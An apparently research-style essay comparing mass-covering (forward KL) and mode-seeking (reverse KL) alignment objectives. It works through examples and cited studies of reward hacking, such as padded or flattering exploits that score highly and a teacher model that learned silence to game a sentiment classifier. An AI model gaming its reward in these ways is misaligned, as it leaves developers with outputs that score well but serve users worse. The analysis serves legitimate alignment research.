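# Do mass-covering alignment objectives resist reward hacking or preserve harmful responses?

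## The reward-tilted distribution and two ways to fit it

A large language model first learns to continue text of every kind. In later stages, called alignment training or post-training, developers change which responses the model is likely to give. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model before this final step is the reference model, and π_ref is its distribution over responses.

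The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect approximation of the true reward, which is the value a response has for the designers. Reward hacking is a gain in proxy reward that comes from errors in this approximation, with no gain or even a loss in true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list padding, flattery and invented justifications among its common forms.

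Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked kitchen drain. A good answer recommends a plunger. A second answer is two pages of courteous, well-formatted text with no working method, and the reward model scores it highest because the human raters tended to like long and courteous text. This answer is an exploit, a response whose proxy reward is far above its true reward. A third answer recommends pouring in bleach and an acid cleaner together, which releases chlorine gas. The reference model gives this answer only occasionally. It belongs to the model's harmful tail, the unsafe responses to which the model assigns low but nonzero probability.

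Some researchers expect less reward hacking if training makes the model cover a whole distribution of desirable responses instead of maximizing the reward score. A model that must keep many kinds of answer cannot put all its probability on one that exploits the reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this argument for image and DNA generators in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. They attribute over-optimization of the reward partly to "mode-seeking" training, which concentrates on one or a few peaks of a distribution, and they propose a "mass-covering" alternative.

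Others conclude from the same premise that a model that must cover every response must also cover harmful ones, including the bleach answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that mode-seeking can be preferable when a model should imitate some aspects of its demonstrations and discard the rest. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a mode-seeking objective in safety training to drive the model towards a single, explicit way of refusing.

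These expectations could both be true, but they are vague until we know which distribution the model has to cover.

### The target

In much of this work the answer is the reward-tilted distribution, or the target for short. For a given prompt it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is a response, r(y) is its proxy reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the score, and rescales. The number β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. With a large β the target stays close to π_ref, and with a small β the reward counts for more.

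When β is small, even a small difference in reward can make one response far more likely than another under the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the higher-reward response is more than 10^43 times as likely under the target.

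For the drain question, suppose the proxy rewards are 2 for the good answer, 4 for the exploit and 0 for the bleach answer. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is exact up to rounding.

| Distribution | Good answer | Exploit | Bleach answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Target, β = 4 | 97.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Target, β = 1 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 0.26% |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 0.02% |
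| Target, β = 0.25 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0.00002% |

Both bad answers have nonzero probability under the target distribution at every β. Lowering β reduces the probability of the bleach answer almost to zero, because the reward model correctly scores it as poor, but it also shifts most of the probability to the exploit.

### Penalized reward maximization as a fit to the target

The target may look like an arbitrary construction. In fact it is what standard RLHF already aims at. The usual objective is the average proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model:

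J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

E_π is the average over responses drawn from the model π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so KL(p || q) and KL(q || p) generally differ. Putting both parts of J under one average gives

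J(π) = E_π[r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y)]

By the definition of the target, r(y) + β log π_ref(y) equals β log π*(y) + β log Z. Substituting this yields

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Since Z does not depend on π, maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π || π*). Reward maximization with this penalty therefore fits π to the tilted target.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) built a general view of alignment training on this equivalence. It treats the reference model as a prior, the reward as evidence and the target as the resulting posterior. The algebra was older, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) calls it a known result in earlier work on control as inference. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) also proves it and notes that Ziegler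 and colleagues had mentioned the optimum in 2019 without a derivation. The Bayesian paper's more useful contribution is to separate the developer's choice of target from the problem of approximating it, because either step can go wrong while the other goes well.

### What each direction penalizes

Minimizing KL(π || π*) is called a reverse KL fit. This objective averages over the model's own responses, so it penalizes the model for putting probability on responses that are unlikely under the target. It adds almost no penalty for leaving out a response that the target includes, which is why researchers call it mode-seeking.

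A forward KL fit minimizes KL(π* || π), which averages over the target's responses and penalizes the model for giving them too little probability. It is called mass-covering for this reason. *TMPO* (2026) states that the forward penalty on any response in the target goes to infinity as the model's probability for that response goes to zero, while a response with zero probability under the model contributes nothing to reverse KL.

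The infinite penalty protects the bleach answer only weakly, because the target's probability weights the penalty and the logarithm grows slowly. With the target at β = 1, if a model gives the bleach answer one time in a million, the bleach term in the forward KL is about 0.02. If the model cuts the exploit to one in a million instead, the exploit's term is about 0.79, almost forty times as large. The forward direction therefore protects any exploit in the target much more strongly than it protects the harmful tail, which weakens the case for mass-covering as a cure for reward hacking.

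A related difficulty is that forward KL only weakly penalizes responses that the target hardly contains. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares a bell curve with a model that has moved 5% of its probability to a new peak six standard deviations away. With a slight harmless drift already present, the new peak raised forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. As the peak moved further out, reverse KL grew with the square of the distance, while forward KL did not change. If a model invents an exploit far outside the target, reverse KL therefore penalizes it much more heavily.

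### Both fits have the same minimum

These differences appear only when the model misses the target. Each divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so both fits reach π* if the model can represent it and training succeeds. At β = 1, both then give the exploit 7.1% of the time and the bleach answer 0.26% of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues show this in a small simulation. When they fit a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks, the reverse fit settles on one peak and the forward fit stretches across them, as textbook intuition suggests. When they fit a flexible model with a free probability for every outcome, both directions recover the whole distribution. They argue that the textbook intuition does not necessarily carry over to models as flexible as language models.

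By Pinsker's inequality, if either the forward or the reverse KL between the policy and the target is below δ, no response's probability differs from the target's by more than √(δ/2). *TMPO* presents this guarantee as an advantage that forward KL has even near the minimum and that reward maximization with reverse KL cannot offer, but a reverse KL fit to the same target has the same guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't help much with rare responses, because a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of seven percentage points, many times the bleach answer's entire probability.

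### Three objectives that are easy to confuse

Much of the evidence on mass-covering comes from comparing objectives that differ in more than the direction of a divergence, so this section distinguishes three of them.

**Maximizing reward with no penalty.** The optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, which for the drain question is the exploit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a flawless reward, so it is a separate problem from reward hacking. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use this objective, with no KL penalty to a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and coauthors found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward, and they chose β = 0. Lambert adds that rewards a program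 can verify, which are common in such training, are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models are.

Forward KL and reverse KL fits to the tilted target should both hack less than unpenalized maximization. An experiment that compares a forward KL fit with unpenalized maximization therefore cannot show that mass-covering caused the result, because only the forward KL fit has a tilted target.

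Minimizing forward KL fits the same reward-tilted target, π*, as standard RLHF, but measures the divergence in the opposite direction. It requires samples from π*, which nobody can draw directly. GX-Chen and colleagues note that, given such samples, the gradient is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They suggest viewing methods that generate many responses and fine-tune on the high-scoring ones as rough approximations of this objective. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues study another approach, distributional policy gradients, which draw responses from the current model and weight each by its unnormalized target probability divided by its probability under the model.

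**Maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty.** Here the developer keeps the reward term of J and replaces the penalty with β KL(π_ref || π). GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, despite the similar name, this is not a forward KL fit. For rewards in general, its gradient is not that of a forward KL fit to any fixed target. Its optimum divides each reference probability by the gap between a constant and the reward, whereas the tilted distribution multiplies it by an exponential of the reward. The difference can be large. In the drain example at β = 1, this objective's optimum gives the good answer 48%, the exploit 51% and the bleach answer 0.5%. The tilted target with the same β gives the good answer more probability and the other two less.

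In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained video and image generators with a forward KL penalty that anchored them to a fixed dataset, and credited this anchor with resisting reward hacking. On one text-to-video test, a rival method reached a higher proxy reward (0.715 against 0.604), but human viewers preferred the anchored model's videos by 10.5 percentage points. Ye and colleagues recognize that replacing the usual penalty with forward KL gives the wrong optimum, so in their theory they transform the reward to restore the tilted target. Their practical algorithm omits that transformation, which makes it close to reward maximization with a forward KL penalty. Their result therefore applies most directly to that objective, combined with the use of fixed data.

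### Where a difference can arise

Models trained with two alignment methods can differ in how much they hack the reward or how much harmful behavior they preserve because of the target distribution, how the model is fitted to it, or the training process.

Methods' targets differ more often than their names suggest. Lee and colleagues fit a tilted distribution by forward KL, but they rebuild it each round from the current model instead of the original. If every round succeeded, the tilts would compound, and ten rounds would act roughly like one round with a tenth of the β. The target's contents can also reverse the expected effect of covering it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to match a safer teacher. Forward KL alone gave harmful answers 11.83% of the time on average, against 15.42% for an even mixture of forward and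 reverse KL. It also refused harmless requests more often (10.25% against 6.41%), because the model also learned the teacher's caution.

When two methods share a target that the model cannot match exactly, the direction of the divergence determines which errors the model makes.

The training process includes everything else that keeps a run from reaching its minimum, such as where the samples come from and when training stops. Its effects are easily mistaken for effects of the divergence. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) on why reinforcement learning, which corresponds to reverse KL, makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning, which corresponds to forward KL. The whole difference came from training on the model's own samples instead of a fixed dataset. Unfinished training can also leave harmful responses in place under either divergence. In the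 drain example, the reference model gives the bleach answer 2% of the time and the target at β = 1 gives it 0.26% of the time. A run that stops early may still give it 1% of the time, and most of that 1% is due to stopping early.

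## How far the tilted target limits reward hacking

If training succeeds completely, forward and reverse KL fits both produce π*, and any hacking that remains comes from the target. This is the most favorable case for anyone who hopes that covering the target will prevent reward hacking. It is also easy to analyze, because the constant Z cancels when we compare two responses. GX-Chen and colleagues give the comparison as

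log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

The first term on the right measures how much more likely response a is than the other response under the reference model. The second measures the effect of the reward. A rare exploit is much less likely than a good answer under the reference model, but that gap is fixed, while the effect of the reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. If the exploit has the higher proxy reward, the target gives it a higher probability than the good answer whenever β is small enough.

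### One setting for two dangers

For example, a prompt might have four possible responses. The reward model scores three of them correctly: a good answer (1), an ordinary answer (0) and a harmful answer (−1). The fourth is an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million samples. Its proxy reward is 3 and its true reward is 0.

| Distribution | Good | Ordinary | Harmful | Exploit | Average true reward |
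|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.59 |
| Target, β = 1 | 80.6% | 19.3% | 0.18% | 0.001% | 0.80 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 98.3% | 1.2% | 0.0005% | 0.49% | 0.98 |
| Target, β = 0.15 | 49.3% | 0.04% | 0.000001% | 50.7% | 0.49 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.12% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At β = 1 the exploit is negligible, but the model still gives the harmful answer about once in 550 tries. At β = 0.25 the harmful answer falls to about once in 180,000, while the exploit rises to once in 205. At β = 0.1 the harmful answer has all but vanished, and so has the good one. As in the drain example, a developer who can change only β reduces one danger by increasing the other. (A harmful response that the reward model scores highly behaves like the exploit in this table.)

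The good answer and the exploit are equally likely at β = 2/log(600,000), or about 0.15. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, this crossover would fall to about 0.10, because rarity protects against exploits only logarithmically. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, an exploit with this reward advantage would have to be more than 10^868 times rarer than the good answer to remain less likely.

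### When true reward must fall

The average true reward in the table climbs from 0.59 to 0.98 and then collapses. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude that, for any bounded true reward, the average has at most one such turning point as optimization gets stronger. Their theorem covers tilted distributions and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the model.

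This claim is too strong. True reward has two turning points if the example includes a fifth response, an excellent answer with a true reward of 1, a proxy reward of 4 and a reference probability of 10^−30. As β falls, the target moves from the good answer to the exploit at about β = 0.15, then to the fifth response at about β = 0.018, so true reward rises, collapses and recovers. The proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of the tilt. The conclusion holds if true reward, plotted against proxy reward, climbs to a single peak and then declines, as it does for the original four responses.

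The most important conclusion for reward hacking still holds, which is that enough tilting eventually lowers average true reward if true reward declines where proxy reward is highest. A proxy that is accurate on all other responses cannot prevent this, because at a small enough β the target consists almost entirely of the responses with the highest proxy reward.

Khalaf and colleagues also find that the average true reward stops rising when the covariance between true and proxy reward, measured under the tilted distribution, reaches zero. In the four-response example, this happens at β ≈ 0.25. More tilting helps only while a higher proxy reward goes with a higher true reward among the responses that the target already favors. A reward model's accuracy on typical responses from the reference model is a poor guide to whether this holds.

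Their experiments confirm that reward hacking can occur without training the language model. In one, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy reward differ from the true reward only in the top few percent of scores. The true reward from best-of-n still rose and then fell as n increased. When the rewards differed in the top 5%, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen strength gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, which served as the gold reward model. When a small model's scores always conflicted with the gold scores, the best strength was zero, which leaves the reference model unchanged.

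These results bear on the target because best-of-n comes close to it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how much reward the tilted target gains over the reference model:

E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = β (KL(π* || π_ref) + KL(π_ref || π*))

The identity follows from taking the logarithm of the target's formula, averaging it under each of the two distributions, and subtracting. Tilting gives the highest reward possible at a given KL(π || π_ref), so the result is an upper limit for real methods. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n was on or near the limit for every n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed far below it. Experiments with either algorithm are weak evidence about the target because the trained model may be far from the target.

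Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model, a cap the tilted target doesn't have. With 10,000 draws, a one-in-a-million exploit therefore appears at most 1% of the time, whatever its score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated their limit from 10,000 samples per prompt, so their curves would usually not reflect such an exploit.

### Large errors and their tails

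The example so far used a chosen number for the exploit's error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when errors can be arbitrarily large. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises, and light-tailed otherwise.

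If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies can provably achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If errors in the proxy cause the heavy tail and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of these policies ends up no higher than the reference model's. To raise the average proxy reward by roughly c or more, a policy can raise the total probability of responses that score above a very high threshold t to c/t, since each of these responses scores at least t.

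The KL divergence needed to raise the average score depends on the tail of the score distribution. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and we want to raise the average by 10. With t = 1,000, we can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, which takes 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With t = 1,000,000, we only need to raise the probability to 0.001%, which takes 0.0003 nats. If the chance is instead e^−t, which is light-tailed, both changes take about 10 nats, so a higher t doesn't reduce the divergence.

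If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the tilted target's normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β, so the target does not exist. Real models produce responses of limited length, which keeps Z finite, but a few responses with extreme rewards can still account for most of it.

Kwa and colleagues also show that lowering β raises the average true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, independence means that the target reweights true reward exactly as it would if there were no error. The errors also grow, but they don't reduce the true reward.

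This is the best theoretical support for the idea that the target resists hacking, but it depends heavily on the proxy's errors being independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward, but its errors are confined to responses with a true reward between −1 and 1. Under the tilted target, the average true reward then stays below 1 at every β, even though far better responses exist and the proxy scores them without error. Responses that the proxy greatly overrates draw probability away from them. The four-response example similarly breaks independence, because its only error is on a worthless response. Its rewards are all bounded, yet at β = 0.1 the target still produces the exploit 99.9% of the time.

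To see which case describes real reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and a model built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, which is light-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens also looked light-tailed for the Pythia model, but were ambiguous for Starling. They then searched for strings that would get the highest scores from Starling. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing that string 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the chat model by 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. By the log-ratio formula, the string would outweigh the chat model's average-scoring output only at β below about 0.0014, and the chat model's own high-scoring responses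 would push that threshold lower.

Meaningless strings are thus an unlikely form of reward hacking at moderate β. Fluent exploits, such as padding and flattery, are much more probable under the reference model, and a search for high-scoring strings does not measure them. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. They point out that earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward fell under heavy optimization, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

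### Averaging several reward models

The target for a flawed reward has a useful second description. Write π*_true for the target we would get from the true reward, and e(y) for the error on response y. Then

π*(y) ∝ π*_true(y) exp(e(y)/β)

The error adds a second tilt to the correct one, multiplying each response's weight by exp(error/β). In the four-response example, the exploit's error of 3 multiplies its weight by about 20 at β = 1, 160,000 at β = 0.25 and 10^13 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same exponential to calculate how much the error reduces the true reward.

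If errors cause harm through the exponential, reducing them before tilting should be effective. One common way is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with n reward models, the true reward of the resulting target approaches that of the ideal target at a rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reward models are independent and correct on average for every response.

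Suppose one reward model in four gives the exploit a score of 3 and the rest give it 0. The average is 0.75, below the good answer's score of 1, so the exploit does not overtake the good answer at any β. But if the human raters preferred long and courteous text, all the reward models trained on their judgments will tend to overrate it. The average is then still 3, and the target is as bad as before. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work, which is a large omission because padding and flattery are errors of this kind.

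In the simplified model of Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*), m equally good scorers whose scores have correlation η provide as much evidence as m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent scorers. With η = 0.5, ten scorers provide as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of scorers provides more than two would.

They also propose giving the scorers different weights, using a small set of questions with known answers to choose them. A weight can be negative if a scorer is wrong so often that the answers it disapproves of are more likely to be right. On the science benchmark ScienceQA, they paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward model of adjustable accuracy. As the reward model got worse, the calibrated target relied more on the vision-language model, whereas following the reward alone made the answers as bad as the reward model. On grade-school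 mathematics problems, they pooled four language models. When Qwen2-1.5B wrote the candidate answers, calibrated pooling was right 64.2% of the time, against 44.1% for single samples and 63.2% for the best version of best-of-n. When the candidates came from Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, best-of-n did slightly better than calibrated pooling (84.5% against 83.9%).

Calibration of this kind corrects errors that are common enough to appear in the calibration set. In the mathematics experiment, that set had 200 questions with up to 200 answers each, or at most 40,000 answers. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would most likely not appear among them.

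### What the reference model fails to rule out

An exploit's low probability under the reference model is the main limit on its probability in the target. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that we can't assume this limit is strong enough to keep truly unacceptable behavior unlikely at every practical β, because the reference model only predicts what people would do and may give too much probability to behavior they would avoid.

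Their first point is that a policy can have a small KL divergence from a model that predicts a trusted person without having a small divergence from the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the model gives it a small probability because the action can't be ruled out. The prediction is good, so the KL divergence from the person to the model is small. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model. But the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never does.

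Their main theorem is about how much probability such a model must leave on bad behavior. They consider an ideal Bayesian predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about the trusted people and favors those that a shorter program can express.

1. Take any hypothesis about how the people act. Build a second hypothesis that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts near-maximal reward-seeking.
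2. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. If these are simple, the addition is short, and the second hypothesis keeps a meaningful share of the weight.
3. No past data can count against the second hypothesis, because the two have made identical predictions so far.
4. Once the event happens, a policy can adopt the reward-seeking behavior. Its total KL cost is at most about the length of the added code, however long the behavior then continues.

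More data helps little. It makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In the log-ratio formula, a simple exploit in a new situation has a bounded disadvantage, which a small enough β overcomes.

They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral served as both teacher and student in a chat. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive, as scored by a sentiment classifier. Each episode had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to the original Mixtral. The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and mutual silence is a simple pattern that the original model is likely to continue once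 it has begun. The first few silences therefore used most of the KL budget, and the rest added little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a trained model can always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stayed silent like this in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget fixed, silence was at least as frequent, and it was more frequent under the larger budget. KL divergence per token, which developers often monitor, can therefore be reassuringly small even when the whole response has gone wrong.

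The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, and the experiment tests only part of the argument. Silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, so the experiment does not test the link between simplicity and maximal reward. It also used PPO, which may not have found the best policy within its budget. Still, it shows that a real language model assigned more probability to a simple bad pattern than its training data plausibly justified.

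Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model. Their "pessimistic" predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and the leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help instead. If no trusted person would ever take an action, then with high probability the predictor gives it zero probability, and so the tilted target does too, whatever the value of β. The method is currently intractable, and they could not test it on a language model.

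### Tilting more than once

All of this assumes that π_ref stays fixed. If a method instead rebuilds its target each round from the current model, as Lee and colleagues' method does, the tilts compound. After k successful rounds the distribution is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

In the four-response example, four rounds at β = 1 produce the distribution in the table's row for β = 0.25, and ten rounds produce the one for β = 0.1. The exploit overtakes the good answer in the seventh round, when its probability rises from 21% to 67%. Each round moves the distribution by at most half a nat, but after ten rounds it is 13.8 nats from the original model, so someone who checked only the distance per round would miss the total shift.

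Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, describe this drift in image generators. A fixed reference becomes a poor guide as training proceeds, so several methods move it towards the current model. If it follows the model too closely, the drift can amplify reward hacking. They keep the moving reference but add a KL penalty that anchors the model to the original reference. They report less reward hacking, judged by preference scores that they did not use in training.

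The log-ratio formula suggests why an anchor should help. Suppose both penalties are reverse KL, with strength β_old for the moving reference and β_anchor for the original model. Repeated rounds then converge to the ordinary tilted target with β = β_anchor, and the moving reference affects only how quickly they converge. Without the anchor, the model keeps moving toward the highest-scoring response.

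### Changing the penalty or the reward

If the usual target is the problem, a developer could choose another one. The forward KL penalty is an obvious candidate for anyone attracted to mass-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum by setting the derivative of the objective to the same value, Λ, for every response:

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, so π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ must exceed the highest reward, and its exact value makes the probabilities sum to one.

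In the four-response example at β = 1, this target gives the exploit a probability of 57%, compared with 0.001% under the ordinary tilted target. When Λ is close to 3, the other three responses total only 43%, and small changes to Λ barely affect that total. The exploit must receive the remaining 57%, which requires Λ to be within two millionths of 3. An exploit a thousand times rarer would also get 57%.

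The forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref || π), only weakly discourages reward hacking because it averages over the reference model's responses, where the exploit hardly occurs. Moving half of all probability to the exploit raises this penalty by only 0.7 nats, because every other response becomes just half as likely. The same shift raises the usual penalty, KL(π || π_ref), by 6.2 nats. A policy optimized with the forward KL penalty can even give probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model, if its reward is higher than that of anything the reference model can produce. The tilted target never does this.

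The same β may not be comparable across the two objectives, so a fairer comparison chooses β separately for each to hold the exploit at 1%. The forward KL penalty then requires β ≈ 2.3 and leaves the harmful answer at 0.57%, while the tilted target requires β ≈ 0.23 and leaves it at about three in a million. On this example, the forward KL penalty is worse on both reward hacking and harmful responses, which one could not tell from the term "mass-covering". This matters in practice because, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

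They propose a different change, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which alters the reward. It addresses a loss of diversity: when two correct answers have equal rewards, the tilted target keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had. MARA picks a threshold τ and an anchor z, the most probable response under π_ref that scores at least τ. It leaves rewards below τ alone, and replaces the others with

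r̄(y) = r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

The logarithm exactly cancels each response's handicap under the reference model, so every response above the threshold gets the same probability.

With τ = 1 in the example, both the good answer and the exploit qualify. The good answer is the anchor, and the exploit is no longer at a 600,000-fold disadvantage.

| Target | Good, β = 1 | Harmful, β = 1 | Exploit, β = 1 | Good, β = 0.1 | Harmful, β = 0.1 | Exploit, β = 0.1 |
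|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 80.6% | 0.18% | 0.001% | 0.12% | almost 0 | 99.9% |
| Forward KL penalty | 30.0% | 0.25% | 56.7% | 3.0% | 0.025% | 95.7% |
| MARA, τ = 1 | 44.6% | 0.10% | 44.6% | 50.0% | almost 0 | 50.0% |
| Tilted, rewards capped at 1 | 80.6% | 0.18% | 0.0001% | almost 100% | almost 0 | 0.0002% |

At β = 1, MARA makes the exploit about 45,000 times as likely as the ordinary target does. At β = 0.1, it halves the exploit's share, because it gives no extra weight to responses that score further above the threshold. The number of exploits above the threshold matters instead. With 99 of them and one good answer, the good answer's share could not exceed 1%.

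In practice MARA adjusts only the responses that turn up in a training batch, so a one-in-a-million exploit may never receive its bonus. Still, GX-Chen and colleagues' own results from one small experiment are encouraging. They trained a small chat model on open-ended questions with a learned reward model, then scored it with a different one. MARA with the usual KL penalty scored 1.45 on the second reward model, against 1.28 for RLOO, a similar algorithm without the adjustment, although MARA's training reward was slightly lower. Reward hacking would produce the opposite pattern, with a higher training reward and a lower score on the second model.

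The last row of the table shows what happens if the developer keeps a threshold without equalizing, by cutting all rewards above 1 down to 1. The exploit loses its advantage over the good answer but keeps its handicap, so lowering β removes the harmful answer without bringing back the exploit. In this example, a cap avoids the trade-off that changing β alone cannot, because 1 happens to be the score at which the reward model stops being reliable. A cap set too low discards real differences in quality, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this can itself misspecify the reward. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

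## Forward and reverse KL when the model cannot match the target

Go, Korbak and colleagues point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) that when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target, the best available model can depend strongly on which divergence the developer chose.

### A choice between two imperfect policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the model can take only one of two forms, a narrow policy or an even one.

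| Distribution | Response A | Response B | Response C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.9% | 0.2% | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Even policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.39 | 1.44 |

Minimizing forward KL selects the even policy, and minimizing reverse KL selects the narrow one. The narrow policy has a high forward KL because it gives response C almost no probability, which adds 1.95 to the sum. The even policy has a high reverse KL because it gives a third of its probability to response B, which has almost no probability under the target. This adds 1.71 to the sum.

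Suppose that A is a good answer and C is an exploit. The even policy gives the exploit a third of the time, which is less often than the target does. The narrow policy gives it 1% of the time, but the mirror-image policy, which gives it 98% of the time, has the same reverse KL. If training is equally likely to end at either of these two policies, the exploit's average share is 49.5%, close to its share in the target, even though any single model gives the exploit either 1% or 98% of the time.

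If B is instead an unsafe response, the even policy looks worse, because it raises B's probability from 0.2% to 33.3%, about 167-fold, while the narrow policy raises it fivefold. The example can therefore be used for or against mass-covering objectives, depending on which response is labeled bad. Both divergences depend only on the probabilities in the target and the model, not on true reward, so neither can distinguish a peak caused by a reward-model error from one caused by a good answer.

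### Which peak a reverse KL fit keeps

When the peaks are unequal, a reverse KL fit favors the heavier one. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on making video generators faster, gives an exact result for a target made of separate peaks with weights w₁, w₂, and so on. If the model can copy only one peak, copying peak i gives a reverse KL of −log wᵢ, so the best fit copies the heaviest peak. Such a model would drop an exploit that makes up 40% of the target, but would produce only the exploit if it made up 60%. In the earlier four-response example, the exploit overtakes the good answer at β ≈ 0.15. The target changes gradually around that value, whereas a one-peak fit would switch abruptly from no hacking to constant hacking. Every one-peak model omits part of the target and so has an infinite forward KL, which means forward KL cannot be used to rank them.

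If the model copies a peak imperfectly, the reverse KL also includes the cost of the imperfect copy:

KL(Q || π*) = KL(Q || Pᵢ) − log wᵢ

Here Q is the model and Pᵢ is the distribution within the peak it copies. A peak that is easy to copy can therefore give a lower reverse KL than a heavier one that is hard to copy. Suppose good answers make up 70% of the target and exploits the other 30%. If the model can imitate the exploits exactly but can only imitate the good answers with a divergence of 1, the reverse KL is 1.20 for copying the exploits and 1.36 for copying the good answers, so minimizing it leads the model to copy the exploits. This could easily happen with real exploits, since padding a response is simpler than solving a hard problem.

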